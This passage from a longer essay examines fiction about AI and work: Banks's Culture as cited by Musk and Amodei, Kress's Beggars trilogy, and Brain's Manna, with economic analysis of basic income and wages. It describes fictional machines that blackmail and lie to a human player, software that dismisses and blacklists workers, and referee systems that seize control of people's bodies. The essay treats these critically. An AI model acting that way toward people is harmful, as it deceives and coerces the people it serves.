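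Elon Musk connected the Culture novels to jobs in November 2023, in a public conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. When Sunak asked about work, Musk replied that "there will come a point where no job is needed", according to the transcript printed in Skeptic. He said people would have "universal high income" instead of universal basic income, and the hard part would be finding meaning. In the same answer, he recommended Banks's novels as by far the best picture of a future with AI.

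Musk uses "universal high income" to mean an unconditional payment to everyone, usually from the government, that is large enough to live on very well. Fortune (2026) noted that he had said little else about how it would work. He added some detail on 17 April 2026, when he proposed federal cheques as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the cheques would not cause inflation because robots would increase output by far more than the money supply grew (Washington Times, 2026).

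The arithmetic is sound if robots do raise output enough. Suppose a country makes 100 loaves a year and spends $100 on them, or $1 each. Robots raise output to 1,000 loaves. If spending stays at $100, the price falls to 10 cents. If the government then hands out another $400 and people spend it all on bread, a loaf still costs only 50 cents. But a person with no wage, savings or cheque can't pay even 10 cents. Falling prices therefore don't solve the demand problem, and the outcome still depends on who receives the money and whom the government taxes.

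Musk has gone back and forth on whether money will matter. In June 2026, the month SpaceX's stock market listing made him the first trillionaire, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that money would "stop being relevant". When Diamandis asked about Musk's own fortune, he said it was only a percentage of the companies he had built (Rogelberg, 2026). A month later, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he said that there might have to be large-scale redistribution and that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", but also that money would be irrelevant within a decade. These positions are consistent if the redistribution is only for the transition, but he hasn't explained how the transition ends.

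Musk leaves out Banks's account of ownership. Gizmodo reports that when an interviewer from The Economist pointed out that Banks was a socialist, Musk insisted that he wasn't. Musk was wrong, since Banks defended planning in his essay and, as Ferguson notes, publicly supported the Scottish Socialist Party in 2002. In the Culture nobody owns the factories, so nobody has to be taxed to share what the factories make, and there is no government to send cheques. In Musk's version the robots belong to companies, and he holds more than 80 per cent of the votes in one of them, SpaceX. He says this keeps the company to its goal of a colony on Mars. Banks, who mentions a private starship as a status symbol for the "determined megalomaniac", held that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have.

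The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends Musk and Jeff Bezos, another admirer of the books, against a critic who said they had misread them. The Culture's lack of laws and government supports their reading, and Musk accepts rule by machines more openly than many readers do. According to The Economist's summary of *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expects that humans will no longer be in control in ten years.

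Ferguson writes that Musk acknowledged taking his ideas about AI straight from Banks. Musk's recommendation of the novels is weaker evidence of influence than such an acknowledgement would be. It shows that he knows the novels and thinks they describe what he expects, but he also makes robots and sells shares in the companies that make them, which would give him reason enough to forecast abundance even without Banks.

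Boucher and McAvan argue that Special Circumstances, which does harm for the sake of a good outcome, gives technology leaders a model for excusing the damage AI may do on the way to abundance. They show that several of these leaders praise Banks, but none of the remarks they quote appeals to Special Circumstances. Their suggestion that Musk sees himself as the superior intelligence in *Excession* rests largely on the name of his family office. They are more convincing when they describe the novels as a ready-made picture that executives can point to.

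### Dario Amodei and Nick Bostrom

Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on how AI could go well, by discussing *The Player of Games*. He says the Culture rests on principles "not unlike those I've laid out here", and reads Gurgeh's success as a sign that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy can win even at a game designed by a ruthless society. He thinks these values eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy.

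The novel supports this only in part. Gurgeh does come to play in a way that expresses the Culture's values, and that approach succeeds. But machines picked him, blackmailed him and lied to him, and the emperor dies when a disguised Culture drone deflects a shot. The Culture is also an odd example of the rule of law, since Banks says it has manners instead of laws and assigns each murderer a drone that follows them for life. *machina deus*, a post on the blog Continuations, goes further and says Amodei's essay shows a longing to submit to gods.

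Amodei's view of meaning is very close to that of the Mind in *Look to Windward*, though he doesn't cite that book. He writes that he might spend a day getting faster at biking up a mountain, and that it hardly matters to him that somebody else is much better at it. He finds the economic question harder. He expects that people will be able to keep jobs by doing whatever AI does less well or less cheaply for a while, but not in the long run. The possible replacements he lists include a large basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of the answer, and an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding. He doesn't list common ownership. The second proposal would keep the Culture's dependence on machines without its equality, because the AI systems would decide who deserved more.

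Amodei apologises in a footnote for breaking his own rule against using science fiction, which he calls one of the few sources of "expansive thought experiments about the future". He had plainly read Banks and found him useful. By 2026 he was less sure how society would reach the future he had described. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called the earlier essay the dream of a civilisation that had reached adulthood, and doubted whether present institutions were mature enough for the power AI would bring.

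Sam Altman of OpenAI has come closer to Banks on ownership than any other public figure in this debate. He once favoured basic income, but in April 2026 he told The Atlantic that he now preferred "collective ownership". Rogelberg reports the change but doesn't connect it with the novels.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for in a "solved world", where machines can do everything better. In what he calls shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for a living, but people still have to make an effort to stay fit, learn things or bring up their children well. In deep redundancy, machines can take over those efforts too, for example by replacing exercise with a pill. The Mind's mountain climbers are safe from the first kind, but they are safe from the second only if they value the climb for itself. Boucher and McAvan mention Bostrom's book in their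 discussion of Banks and the technology industry, but they give no evidence that he took the idea from the novels, and philosophers could have found it elsewhere, including in Keynes's 1930 essay. Bostrom deliberately leaves out ownership, assuming that politics and distribution have gone well, so that he can study purpose by itself.

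## Nancy Kress's Beggars trilogy: a working elite and an idle majority

The Beggars trilogy, by the American writer Nancy Kress, is about what people who produce a great deal owe to people who produce nothing. "Beggars in Spain" appeared as a magazine novella in 1991 and won both the Hugo and the Nebula, science fiction's main awards. Kress made it the first quarter of a novel with the same title (1993), then wrote *Beggars and Choosers* (1994) and *Beggars Ride* (1996). Well before the end of the first novel, about four-fifths of Americans have no work, only partly because of AI, and live on what the rest provide.

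### Cheap energy, machines and children who never sleep

Kress opens *Beggars in Spain* in a genetics clinic in the early twenty-first century. The inventor Kenzo Yagai has discovered a cheap form of cold fusion, called Y-energy, and the United States is growing rich on it. Roger Camden, a financier, wants to buy a genetic change that will free his future daughter, Leisha, from the need to sleep. The change is so new that the clinic has tried it on only twenty children.

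Because Leisha never sleeps, she has half as much waking time again as someone who sleeps eight hours a night. The Sleepless also turn out to be cleverer and more cheerful than other people, and they don't age. Kress said in Locus' *Nancy Kress* (2010) that she wanted the change to have "absolutely no downside", so that all the trouble would come from how society reacted. In the story, the Olympics bar a Sleepless athlete because nobody else can practise for sixteen hours a day, and some cities forbid the Sleepless to run all-night shops. A man named Calvin Hawke starts a movement whose members buy only what ordinary "Sleepers" make. His factories do well for a time, although their goods are often shoddy and overpriced.

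Machines running on cheap energy take over most manual work. Some displaced workers might have moved into new jobs, but these are in research, finance and administration, where people with purchased genetic enhancements do better. Enhancement alone would not have made everyone else unnecessary. A Sleepless lawyer may type faster than any clerk, but she still gains by hiring one, because an hour in court earns her more than an hour of typing saves. The clerk can't earn a living only when a machine will type for less than the clerk needs to live on. The Sleepless are also few, whereas factories can build as many machines as people will buy. On this reading, machines remove most of the jobs in the trilogy, and enhancement largely determines who gets the rest. A fifth of the population still works because the machines, unlike Banks's Minds, can't yet govern or run companies.

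### Donkeys and Livers

By 2076, American society has three classes. The Sleepless make most of the scientific advances, and many live on an orbital station called Sanctuary. Below them, the "donkeys" run businesses and government and buy the best genes they can afford for their children. The other 80 per cent are "Livers", who have no enhancements and no jobs. They race scooters and go to parties. According to a reader's review of *Beggars In Spain* on Worlds Without End, they can no longer read, and they care about politics only because politicians compete to buy their votes.

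Livers aren't ashamed of any of this. Publishers Weekly's *Beggars and Choosers* describes how they live on the dole but consider themselves aristocrats, while the donkeys sneer at the people they support. A donkey who wants to hold office needs Liver votes, whereas Vonnegut's engineers wanted little from the people across the river except quiet. Speller (2019), in *Beggars in Spain and Beggars and Choosers by Nancy Kress*, calls the relationship "an uneasy symbiosis". The support differs from a basic income because much of it comes as services rather than cash, and all of it depends on politicians wanting to win the next election.

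The Livers, a majority who live by voting for transfers, also depend on having people to tax, and their position is weak if those people can leave. The United States loses its exclusive patents on Y-energy in 2080 and falls into a depression. In 2091 politicians propose to take 92 per cent of the income of Sanctuary's company. In response, Jennifer Sharifi, who leads the station, declares independence and threatens American cities with a biological weapon. Her granddaughter Miranda stops her with the help of the other SuperSleepless, teenagers whom Sanctuary engineered to think even faster. The Livers keep their tax base only because these teenagers turn against their own families.

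### Broken machines and free food

In *Beggars and Choosers* the public machinery starts to fail. Kress shows much of this through Billy Washington, an old Liver in the small town of East Oleanta, New York, who dimly remembers life before the classes separated. Kitchen robots and trains break down because something is eating duragem, a material used in most advanced machines. Livers have relied on donkeys for everything, so they can't repair the machines or easily do without them. According to Kara.Reviews' *Review of Beggars and Choosers*, readers at first suspect the SuperSleepless of trying to force the Livers to look after themselves. Another group turns out to be responsible, though the damage suits Miranda's plans.

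The breakdown is caused by sabotage, so Kress hasn't shown that idleness alone would have ruined the country. An attack on every advanced machine would also hurt a town full of engineers, but they could start repairs. Even Vonnegut's rioters could get a soft-drink machine working again. The Livers have also lost the habit of acting together. Drew Arlen, an artist born a Liver, gives them a kind of guided dream called "The Warrior", after which they want to take risks and help one another. Billy has already begun to do so for the sake of Lizzie, a bright girl. Diana Covington, a donkey government agent, encourages Lizzie to study.

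Miranda's group then hands out vials of a treatment that rebuilds the human body. People who take it can absorb food through their skin from soil and sunlight, and no longer fall ill. The treatment is voluntary, but the SuperSleepless release it without consulting anyone, and Kara.Reviews questions their right to make that decision for humanity. Drew comes to distrust Miranda and tries to stop her.

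Publishers Weekly's *The Beggars' Ride*, a review of the third book, describes Livers surviving outside the cities on the scraps of the rich, even though they can now live on sunlight. Politicians used to buy their votes with food and services, but Livers who no longer need to eat have no reason to trade their votes for food. Once they stop, donkeys have little reason to keep the trains running for them. Livers now depend instead on the SuperSleepless, who alone can make the new vials their children need.

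### What the productive owe to beggars

Yagai is a philosopher as well as an inventor, and Camden brings Leisha up on his ideas. Turlington (2014), in *My Review of Beggars in Spain by Nancy Kress on SF Mistressworks*, quotes a passage from the novella that contains most of the argument:

1. People's worth, to themselves and to society, rests on what they can actually do well.
2. People trade what they do well, and everyone who trades gains.
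3. The basic tool of civilisation is therefore the contract, which both sides enter freely. Coercion is wrong.
4. People with nothing to trade can't offer a contract, so nobody owes them anything.

The fourth step, the harsh conclusion that Yagai's followers draw, doesn't follow from the other three without the further premise that obligations come only from contracts.

Tony Indivino, one of Leisha's Sleepless friends, presses her on this. He asks her to imagine giving a dollar to a beggar on a street in Spain, and then asks what she would owe a hundred beggars, or a thousand, who have nothing to trade and are furious about what she has. Tony thinks the Sleepless should withdraw and defend themselves. Leisha wants to live among Sleepers, but she can't say what she owes the beggars or why.

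Leisha finds an answer through her twin, Alice, whom their mother conceived naturally and their father neglected. When Leisha decides to rescue an abused Sleepless child, Alice plans the kidnapping and does most of it herself. Leisha, who has spent her life ahead of Alice, now needs her. She concludes that trade works less like an exchange between two people than like an ecology, in which one person helps a second, who years later helps a third whom the first has never met, so someone who begs now may later rescue someone else. Leisha later joins a foundation that asks beggars why they are beggars and pays for those who want to become something else. By the end of the first novel, she believes that there are no permanent beggars in Spain.

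This is a good reason not to write anyone off, but it keeps Yagai's assumption that help needs a return, even if the return comes late and from somebody else. If machines can do everything a person might ever offer, that person may be a permanent beggar. Kress shows the difficulty when Miranda's young brother suffers a brain injury that will force him to sleep, and Jennifer has him killed because he can no longer serve the community. He might well have done something useful later, but killing him would be just as wrong if he never could.

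Kress gave a better reply outside the novel, in Lysator's *Interview with Nancy Kress*, a transcript from a 1993 convention. She said that in her early twenties she had been "enraptured" by Ayn Rand, the novelist whose philosophy, objectivism, makes each person responsible only for his or her own life. She still liked Rand's emphasis on responsibility, but she pointed out that Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* contains no children. She argued that Rand could not have included any without contradicting herself, because parents often give up their own good for somebody else's. Humans are a social species, Kress said, and under objectivism nobody would have a duty to help a child being beaten next door. That example is weak, since Rand thought the state should protect people from force. A hungry orphan would have been a better example, because most people would help the child without a contract and without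 knowing whether they would be repaid.

Kress placed Rand at one pole of the story and Ursula Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* at the other. Le Guin's novel describes Anarres, an anarchist world without money or private property. Kress thought it too idealistic, because people also fight over things that have little to do with property. In Lightspeed's *Nancy Kress* (2016), she credited the novelist Bruce Sterling with turning her towards economics. He told her at a workshop that he didn't believe in one of her invented societies because she hadn't "followed the money". She was hurt, but after a couple of weeks she decided he was right. Despite her criticism of Le Guin's novel, she said in 2020 that Anarres was the fictional world she would most like to live in, though she didn't believe anarchy could work. When she asked students in Leipzig to choose between Anarres and its capitalist neighbour,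 only two chose Anarres.

### The objection from inherited advantage

Leisha's father, Camden, bought much of her ability before she was born, although the first step of Yagai's argument treats ability as a person's own achievement. The clinic checks his credit before it discusses the baby. One of the first twenty Sleepless children has died because a parent, worn down by a sleepless baby's crying, shook it too hard, and Camden remarks that the clinic should have chosen parents rich enough to pay for nurses in shifts. Litter lies outside the window, left by homeless people whom the police drove from the park the night before.

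Alice makes the point clearer, because she has the same parents and birthday as Leisha but got neither the genes nor their father's attention. Kress agreed in 2016 that his favour had "a lot to do with" Leisha's success. She told Thacker, in *Tech Flesh 5*, that access to real genetic enhancement would depend on money, at least for a while, as access to expensive medical treatment already does.

A follower of Yagai could give up the first step and keep the third. Leisha may not deserve her talents, but she didn't steal them from Alice, and if people freely pay for her work, the money is hers. This position is stronger, but Kress answers it in the same opening scene, where Leisha's advantage starts with the kind of pressure her father's philosophy condemns. Camden arrives with specifications leaked from the clinic's computers. When the doctor hesitates, Camden mentions a possible lawsuit under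 laws that protect minorities, while insisting that he doesn't want to make threats.

Sanctuary's wealth is a better counterexample to the principle than one man's hypocrisy, which doesn't refute it. The wealth comes from companies registered in the United States, which rely on American law to enforce their patents and contracts. Other citizens help to maintain that law and have to obey it, so they have some claim on the proceeds that isn't begging, though a claim to 92 per cent of income would be hard to justify on this ground alone.

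### How readers have used the trilogy

Libertarians took an early interest. In *Beggars and Choosers*, a review for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, Monsen (1994) admired the first novel's enterprising characters but wrote that "awe and rage" competed in him as he read the second. He complained of straw men and of characters who couldn't stop thinking of government as benevolent, and hoped that a third book would explore voluntary alternatives. His complaint is partly fair, because donkey politicians and the SuperSleepless provide most of what people need in the sequel, and Kress explores private charity and mutual aid much less.

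Kress's portrayal of the majority has also drawn criticism. Another reader's review, Worlds Without End's *Beggars and Choosers*, calls "Liver" and "donkey" slurs rather than names people would use. That overlooks part of the satire, since Livers are proud of not working and "donkey" insults those who do. But Kress makes most of a population illiterate within about two generations, and she assumes that secure support would have this effect without showing why schools, parents or curiosity fail so completely. She was more cautious when discussing a later story, "Nano Comes to Clifford Falls", in Middletown Public Library's *Nancy Kress Interview Feb 2020* (2020). She said that some people can adjust to losing the occupation and structure that work provides, and some can't.

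Other writers have applied the books to politics or genetics. The Stranger's *Free Will at the End of the World* (2012) connected them with that year's American election and the question of what powerful people owe everyone else. According to a reply published by IEET, a think tank, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles discussed both the novella and the novel in an essay on transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology.

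The closest link to basic income comes from Kress herself. In the Asimov's *Q&A with Nancy Kress* (2020), she said she was reading *The War on Normal People* by Andrew Yang, who had just run for president on a promise of monthly payments to every adult, and that she had explored his idea in *Beggars in Spain*. Nothing suggests that Yang had read her work. Neither her interviewers nor her reviewers name a policymaker, a campaigner for basic income or an economist who studies inequality who drew on the trilogy. When an audience member asked her in 1993 whether she was trying to make a difference, Kress replied that she wasn't egotistical enough to think that "anybody with any influence is actually going to listen".

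## Marshall Brain's Manna: software that manages workers and then replaces them

Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) imagines an unemployed majority whose votes have no effect, unlike Kress's Livers, whom politicians keep feeding because they can still vote. Brain, an American engineer and writer who founded the website HowStuffWorks, put the novella online for free. In it, a computer program takes over running a fast-food restaurant, spreads until it manages about half of American workers, and then directs the robots that replace them. The narrator, Jacob Lewis, ends up in a windowless welfare block. He gets out because his father once bought shares in a company whose owners live on what its robots make.

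### A computer in the back corner

Jacob is fifteen when Burger-G, a chain with about 1,000 restaurants, tries out Manna version 1.0 at its branch in Cary, North Carolina. Some of the chain's branches are well run and others are dirty and chaotic, and one bad visit can put a customer off all of them. The new manager is an ordinary PC, and it works as follows:

1. The cash registers show how many customers are coming in, and from this the program predicts when the bins will fill and the toilets will need cleaning. The time clock shows who is on shift. Customers press buttons around the restaurant to report problems.
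2. The program keeps a list of everything that needs doing and gives each worker one task at a time, through a synthesised voice in a headset.
3. It breaks the task into small steps. A worker called Jane, sent to clean the toilets, hears that she should put out the warning cone, then prop the door open, then fetch the mop. After each step she says "OK" and hears the next.
4. The headset tracks where she is, and the program may send a colleague to inspect the result.

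Jacob finds the job easier this way. The voice never shouts, and the girls like it because it doesn't flirt with them. His father, an airline pilot, is appalled and tells him, "You are the eyes and hands for this robot." Managers lose their jobs first because a PC can decide who should mop a floor and when. It can't mop the floor or see whether it is clean, so the lowest-paid people keep their jobs. The program doesn't need anybody's special skill, since anyone can follow its steps. Vonnegut's engineers, by contrast, recorded Rudy Hertz because he was the best machinist in the plant.

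After three months of successful tests, Burger-G installs the program everywhere and dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, about three per restaurant. This saves nearly $100 million a year, or roughly $33,000 per manager. Tighter staffing and faster work save another $150 million, so most of the savings come from the workers who remain. With about 50 staff in each restaurant, that $150 million is $3,000 per worker. A worker on 20 hours a week at the 2003 federal minimum wage of $5.15 an hour earned about $5,400 a year, so Burger-G has saved more than half of such a worker's pay. A saving that large roughly fits Brain's statement that performance nearly doubled, if the chain used the gain to pay for fewer hours.

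In the story, the owners keep all the savings. Jacob's father thinks Joe Garcia, the founder, makes $20 million a year, and Garcia later makes $100 million. Rival chains soon install similar software because they can't compete without it. Normally they would then start to undercut each other and customers would get part of the savings as cheaper burgers, but Brain doesn't mention the price of a burger.

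### Hiring, firing and four minutes ten seconds

The program drew up the weekly rota from the start, and Brain gives it new powers with each release. Version 2.0 can telephone and email, so it reminds people about their shifts and calls in replacements. Version 3.0 can dismiss people. When Steven Canis is late for the third time, he works normally for half an hour before the voice sends him to the back of the store, where a security guard is waiting. The voice then reads him three pages of termination terms, and he has to confirm each paragraph. He can't apply to Burger-G again for five years. Once word gets around, people who are about to be late again ring up and resign.

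Version 4.0 can hire contractors. When the lines in the car park need repainting, the program requests prices from local contractors' computers, checks the contractors' references with hundreds of other Manna systems and hires one in under ten seconds. This version also enforces task times. It tells a worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a task that the industry average is 3 minutes 30 seconds, and anyone who is regularly slow loses their job.

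Jacob's friend Brian works in a giant discount store and walks six or eight miles a day. He never meets a colleague, because the program staggers breaks and plans everyone's route. Brian guesses that it keeps workers apart because talking wastes time. People who never meet also can't easily compare experiences or form a union, though no union appears in the story.

Skilled workers get headsets too. Hospitals divide heart surgery into stages, so that one technician only opens chests and another only does grafts. A single surgeon oversees the operations and handles emergencies. The technicians need much less training than a surgeon and cost less.

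The use of software to schedule, instruct, monitor, rate or dismiss workers is usually called algorithmic management. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as software that wholly or partly automates what human managers traditionally did. Its survey of employers found that 90 per cent of American firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. Because a single tool is enough to be counted, most of those firms probably automate far less of a manager's job than Manna does. But the OECD also notes that such tools don't have to use AI, and Manna 1.0 would have needed little or no AI.

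### Why pay falls to the legal minimum

By now the Manna systems in different companies exchange records of how punctual, quick and pleasant each worker has been. A worker with a bad record can't get a job with any employer that uses the software, and nearly every employer of low-paid staff uses it. Brain concludes that pay must fall to the legal minimum, because a worker's only choice is "minimum wage or zero".

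A simple bargaining model shows what this argument needs. Suppose an hour of Jane's work is worth $12 to the restaurant, and she could earn $8 elsewhere. Any wage between $8 and $12 leaves both sides better off, and they bargain over the $4 in between:

wage = alternative + Jane's share × (value of her work − alternative)

If Jane can get a quarter of the difference, she earns $9. The table shows what happens when her situation changes and the legal minimum is $5.

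| Jane's situation | Alternative | Her share | Bargained wage | Wage paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another employer would pay $8 | $8 | 1/4 | $9 | $9 |
| No other employer will take her | $0 | 1/4 | $3 | $5 |
| No other employer, but she is hard to replace | $0 | 1/2 | $6 | $6 |
| Rivals bid for her | $11 | 1/4 | $11.25 | $11.25 |

A worker with no other job to go to can still get more than the minimum if she is hard to replace, but Brain makes everyone in the story easy to replace. Jane can't negotiate a raise with the software that instructs her through a headset, and it can talk any unemployed person through her job the same afternoon.

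Competition between employers is a bigger difficulty. Jane isn't on the blacklist, and a restaurant that pays her $5 an hour for work worth $12 makes $7 from her. A rival could offer her $6 and still make $6. The first restaurant could answer with $7, and if the bidding continued, her pay would approach $12. The shared records ought to help her, since employers can use them to find the fastest workers as easily as the slowest.

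Employers could agree not to bid for each other's workers, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. Brain relies mainly on mass unemployment to keep pay down. Nobody needs to lure Jane away for $6 while an unemployed person will do nearly the same work for $5. Even then, a profit of $7 an hour would encourage employers to open more restaurants and hire more people, and pay would start to rise once they ran out of unemployed people to hire. Pay therefore stays at the minimum only if machines remove jobs faster than cheap labour creates them. So the story depends on technological unemployment before the robots arrive, which Brain creates through dismissed managers, automated checkouts and work sent overseas.

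The blacklist lowers wages less than Brain suggests. If anything, it helps the workers who aren't on it by removing some of their competitors. It mainly makes workers obedient. Employers sometimes pay more than they have to so that staff will fear losing their jobs, and a blacklist creates the same fear at the minimum wage. When the program calls Jacob in to "help", he has ten minutes to get there, and he can't refuse often. A blacklist is also easier to sustain than an agreement on pay, because every employer has its own reasons to avoid slow workers.

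American fast food offers a partial test. Many chains had clauses in their franchise contracts that stopped one branch from hiring another's staff. The Washington State Attorney General's Office argued that a branch has less reason to give raises when its workers can't move to another, and seven chains agreed to drop the clauses nationwide to avoid a lawsuit. The office's campaign ran from 2018 to early 2020 and also covered other industries. In *The Effect of Franchise No-Poaching Restrictions on Worker Earnings*, Callaci, Gibson and colleagues (2023) used the different dates on which enforcement reached each chain to separate its effect from general changes in pay. Annual earnings in the chains' job advertisements rose by 6.6 per cent, and earnings reported by workers rose by about 4 per cent.

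Brain was therefore right that employers pay less when workers can't easily move. But the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much his blacklist would lower pay, because workers under these clauses could always go to a rival chain.

### Robots that can see

Pilots are the first people in the story to lose their jobs to machines that work without people. Two airline pilots who are secretly terrorists crash their planes into a basketball arena and the Democratic convention, killing nearly 50,000 people. Autopilots and radar can already fly and land a plane, so airlines respond by removing the pilots, and passengers feel safer. Brain never explains what happened to Jacob's father, but by the end all of Jacob's relatives are in welfare blocks.

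Restaurants can't replace their workers with robots until machine vision becomes cheap. A university team links 1,000 games consoles into a computer costing $500,000, and uses it to guide a self-driving car and a walking robot that deliver a pizza. A few years later a chip company sells a vision module that performs as many operations a second for $8,000. Within a year hundreds of manufacturers are showing robots that cook, clean, drive, paint and stack shelves. Burger-G tests a restaurant without staff on the same site in Cary. The program that used to instruct Jane has already divided her job into steps, and it now instructs the robots. Brain gives no price for a complete robot, so readers can't tell from his figures when one becomes cheaper than a minimum-wage worker.

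Brain's early text gave years for most of these events, but he removed them in 2012. The later online version dates the first installation only to May 17, his birthday.

| Year in the early text | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Burger-G installs Manna in Cary |
| 2012 | The chain has dismissed more than 3,000 managers |
| 2014 | Nearly every business with many minimum-wage staff is installing similar software |
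| 2015 | No human airline pilots are left |
| 2023 | The $8,000 vision module goes on sale |
| 2030 | Most large retailers are replacing their staff with robots |
| 2050 | Jacob is in a welfare block |

For most of 20 years, software manages people without replacing them. This long middle stage, in which workers keep their jobs while the jobs get worse, is Brain's main addition to the older stories. Čapek's factories dismiss their workmen as soon as they have Robots, and Rudy Hertz is no longer needed once his tape works. When Brain's robots come, about half of Americans are in low-paid service work, and he leaves out the reinstatement effect altogether, so nobody thinks of anything new for them to do.

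### The welfare blocks

The government has stopped sending welfare cheques by then, because letting people choose how to live is expensive. It houses them in blocks of terrafoam, a cheap building material made by firing foamed clay. Each block is a plain brown cube, 417 feet on each side. A resident gets a windowless room, five feet by ten, with a bed and a television, and Jacob's bathroom is about 200 feet away. Robots clean the building and serve acceptable food in fifteen-minute sittings.

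Each block originally held 76,800 people, and bunk beds are doubling that to 153,600. Brain seems to have worked this out fairly carefully. The original rooms, at fifty square feet each, take up 3.84 million square feet. If each storey is eight feet high, the cube has about nine million square feet of floor space, which leaves more than half for corridors, bathrooms and the cafeteria.

Brain writes that at the higher density, fewer than 1,500 blocks would house everyone on welfare. That allows for up to 230 million people, nearly four-fifths of the American population when he was writing. The number on welfare in the story could be much lower. Brain also says that tens of millions of people lost minimum-wage jobs, and 50 million people, for example, would need only about 330 blocks.

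Jacob keeps working longer than most people, first as a teacher and then as a school administrator, until the program dismisses him one Friday. From his bank balance, his leases and his family's whereabouts, it has already determined that he can't pay the rent and has nobody to stay with. Two robots meet him at the door, ask whether he has any other means of support and put him on a bus. It is odd that he had saved nothing, since he had worked for decades and knew where unemployed people went, but he explains that he leased almost everything he used, as most people did.

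The block has no walls, but robots politely turn back residents who walk too far, giving an excuse such as a rabid dog in the next zone, and sedate anyone who keeps going. Vonnegut's workers could riot, but in Brain's America cameras and microphones cover nearly all public space, the police jail people for discussing a protest, and only candidates whom the rich support can get on the ballot.

In *Review of Marshall Brain, "Manna"* (2014), Karl Widerquist treats this half of the book as the important one for supporters of basic income. He reads it as a warning about a country that responds to a falling need for labour by pushing down wages and then warehousing the workers in housing blocks. The blocks are close to the opposite of a basic income, because residents receive food and shelter instead of cash, qualify only if they have nothing, and can't leave. The policy doesn't serve even the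 owners especially well, because it reduces demand. A character later mentions that the economy shrank as the blocks filled up.

### The Australia Project

After a year, two women, Linda and Cynthia, come to Jacob's room with a catalogue and tell him that he can leave because his father bought two shares in 4GC, Inc., the company behind the Australia Project. Its founder, Eric Renson, came from the open-source movement, whose programmers give their software away. The women explain that Renson thought goods cost money because somebody has to pay workers and the owners of land, energy and materials. A group that owned its own land, energy and materials, and had robots that could build anything, including more robots, would not have to pay anyone.

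Renson raised $1 trillion by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each. He bought 1.5 million square miles of the outback for $250 billion, or about $260 an acre, which gave each shareholder roughly an acre. He spent about $600 billion, or $600 a person, on everything the shareholders needed to be self-sufficient. Even if he had spent all of that on machines, it would have bought each shareholder less than a tenth of one vision module at the price Brain gives. The scheme therefore depends on robots building robots very cheaply from a small start. The rest of Australia later decided to join.

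Every resident gets 1,000 credits a week without having to work for them. An outfit costs 6 credits, and most homes cost between 100 and 500 a week. The credits work as prices because energy and materials are limited, although Linda insists that everything is free. They resemble a basic income, but the money comes from joint ownership rather than tax. The people of the Australia Project therefore don't depend on taxpayers who could leave, as Kress's Livers did. Widerquist notes that the story soon goes beyond basic income, to a society that doesn't need paid labour.

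Brain compares life there to a luxury cruise that somebody has already paid for. Some people lie by the pool, and others invent things or do research because they enjoy it. Larger projects start with pledges. Millions of people put up credits for a trip to a hotel in orbit, engineers volunteered to design space elevators, and robots built them. Volunteers also escort newcomers. Linda has escorted one a year for four years because she finds it fun. With 400,000 people arriving every day, each with an escort, the country needs about 146 million such volunteers a year. Brain assumes that enough people will want to do any job that still needs a person.

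Brain also claims that envy has disappeared in the Australia Project because everybody knows that nobody has more, but this applies only to possessions. A popular clothes designer there wins awards and a following, and others presumably don't. Keynes thought the wish to be ahead of one's neighbours might have no limit, and equal credits don't remove that wish.

About half the residents, including Jacob's old roommate Burt, live almost entirely in virtual reality while a computer feeds and exercises their bodies. They need a little space, plain food and somewhere to exercise, which isn't much more than a terrafoam block provided, but Burt chose this life and can stop. Jacob moves to a copy of colonial Williamsburg, where he builds a house, grows his own food and makes clay pots. He could use any machine in the world but uses hardly any, and he is as happy as he has ever been.

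### Implants and referees

One of the project's nine principles is that nothing is anonymous. The system logs every walk a person takes and every time somebody looks up the route. On Jacob's third day Linda introduces him to Vertebrane, a computer that surgeons install in place of three vertebrae in the neck. It connects to the spinal cord and the nerves from the eyes, ears, nose and tongue. People use it to make calls, watch films, order goods and switch off pain. It also records everything they sense and do.

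Robot referees watch these recordings as they come in. If a man runs at somebody with a raised bat, a referee disconnects his brain from his muscles and takes over his body, and the system then detains him for retraining. It also detains people for shouting obscenities in public. Jacob sees Vertebrane's likeness to Manna at once, a few minutes before Linda tells him about the referees. She answers that Manna gave people no choice and shocked them through a collar when they were slow (no collar appears in the American chapters), whereas with Vertebrane "you are always in control".

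Her better argument is about ownership. Rich people owned Manna and used it to get more work out of everyone else, while the residents own Vertebrane together and make the rules themselves. Brain clearly intends the book's two halves to show similar technology doing harm under one kind of ownership and good under the other. But owning an equal share of the robots doesn't give residents control of the referees, and a small group that took over the referees could stop the other shareholders from moving or voting.

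Jacob asks what would stop someone from turning the population into zombies. Linda, who admits that she is no engineer, tells him that the system learns instead of running programs, considers each new thing consciously and has a stricter moral code than most people. This isn't very reassuring, because people also learn and consider things, and others still deceive them. Widerquist raises the same worry more gently, writing that the characters give a central computer system a lot of power over their lives and bodies, and that some readers will fear its misuse even though the book ignores the danger.

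The book also ignores ordinary disagreement. Newcomers hear that they may live out their own idea of heaven as long as it doesn't unduly interfere with anyone else's, but Brain never shows two people's heavens conflicting or anyone losing a vote. Linda attributes most crime to misunderstanding the rules, which doesn't account for people who understand a rule and think it is wrong. Banks gave such people more thought, and had part of the minority leave when the Culture voted for war.

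### The father's two shares

The book blames America's condition on a small group's ownership of all the resources, but Jacob escapes to this equal society because his father had $2,000 to spare and bought him stock. He is in much the same position as Kress's Leisha, whose father bought her advantages before she was born. In the early text, Jacob's father buys the stock in 2015, when Jacob is about twenty and still working at Burger-G.

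The purchase does fit Brain's economics. Once robots do all the work, people live on what they own, so they need to buy a share while they still earn wages. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help anyone who couldn't follow it, and the Australia Project makes no other provision for them. There are only a billion shares, and Brain doesn't explain whether children born in Australia receive one, or how the resources would stretch if they did.

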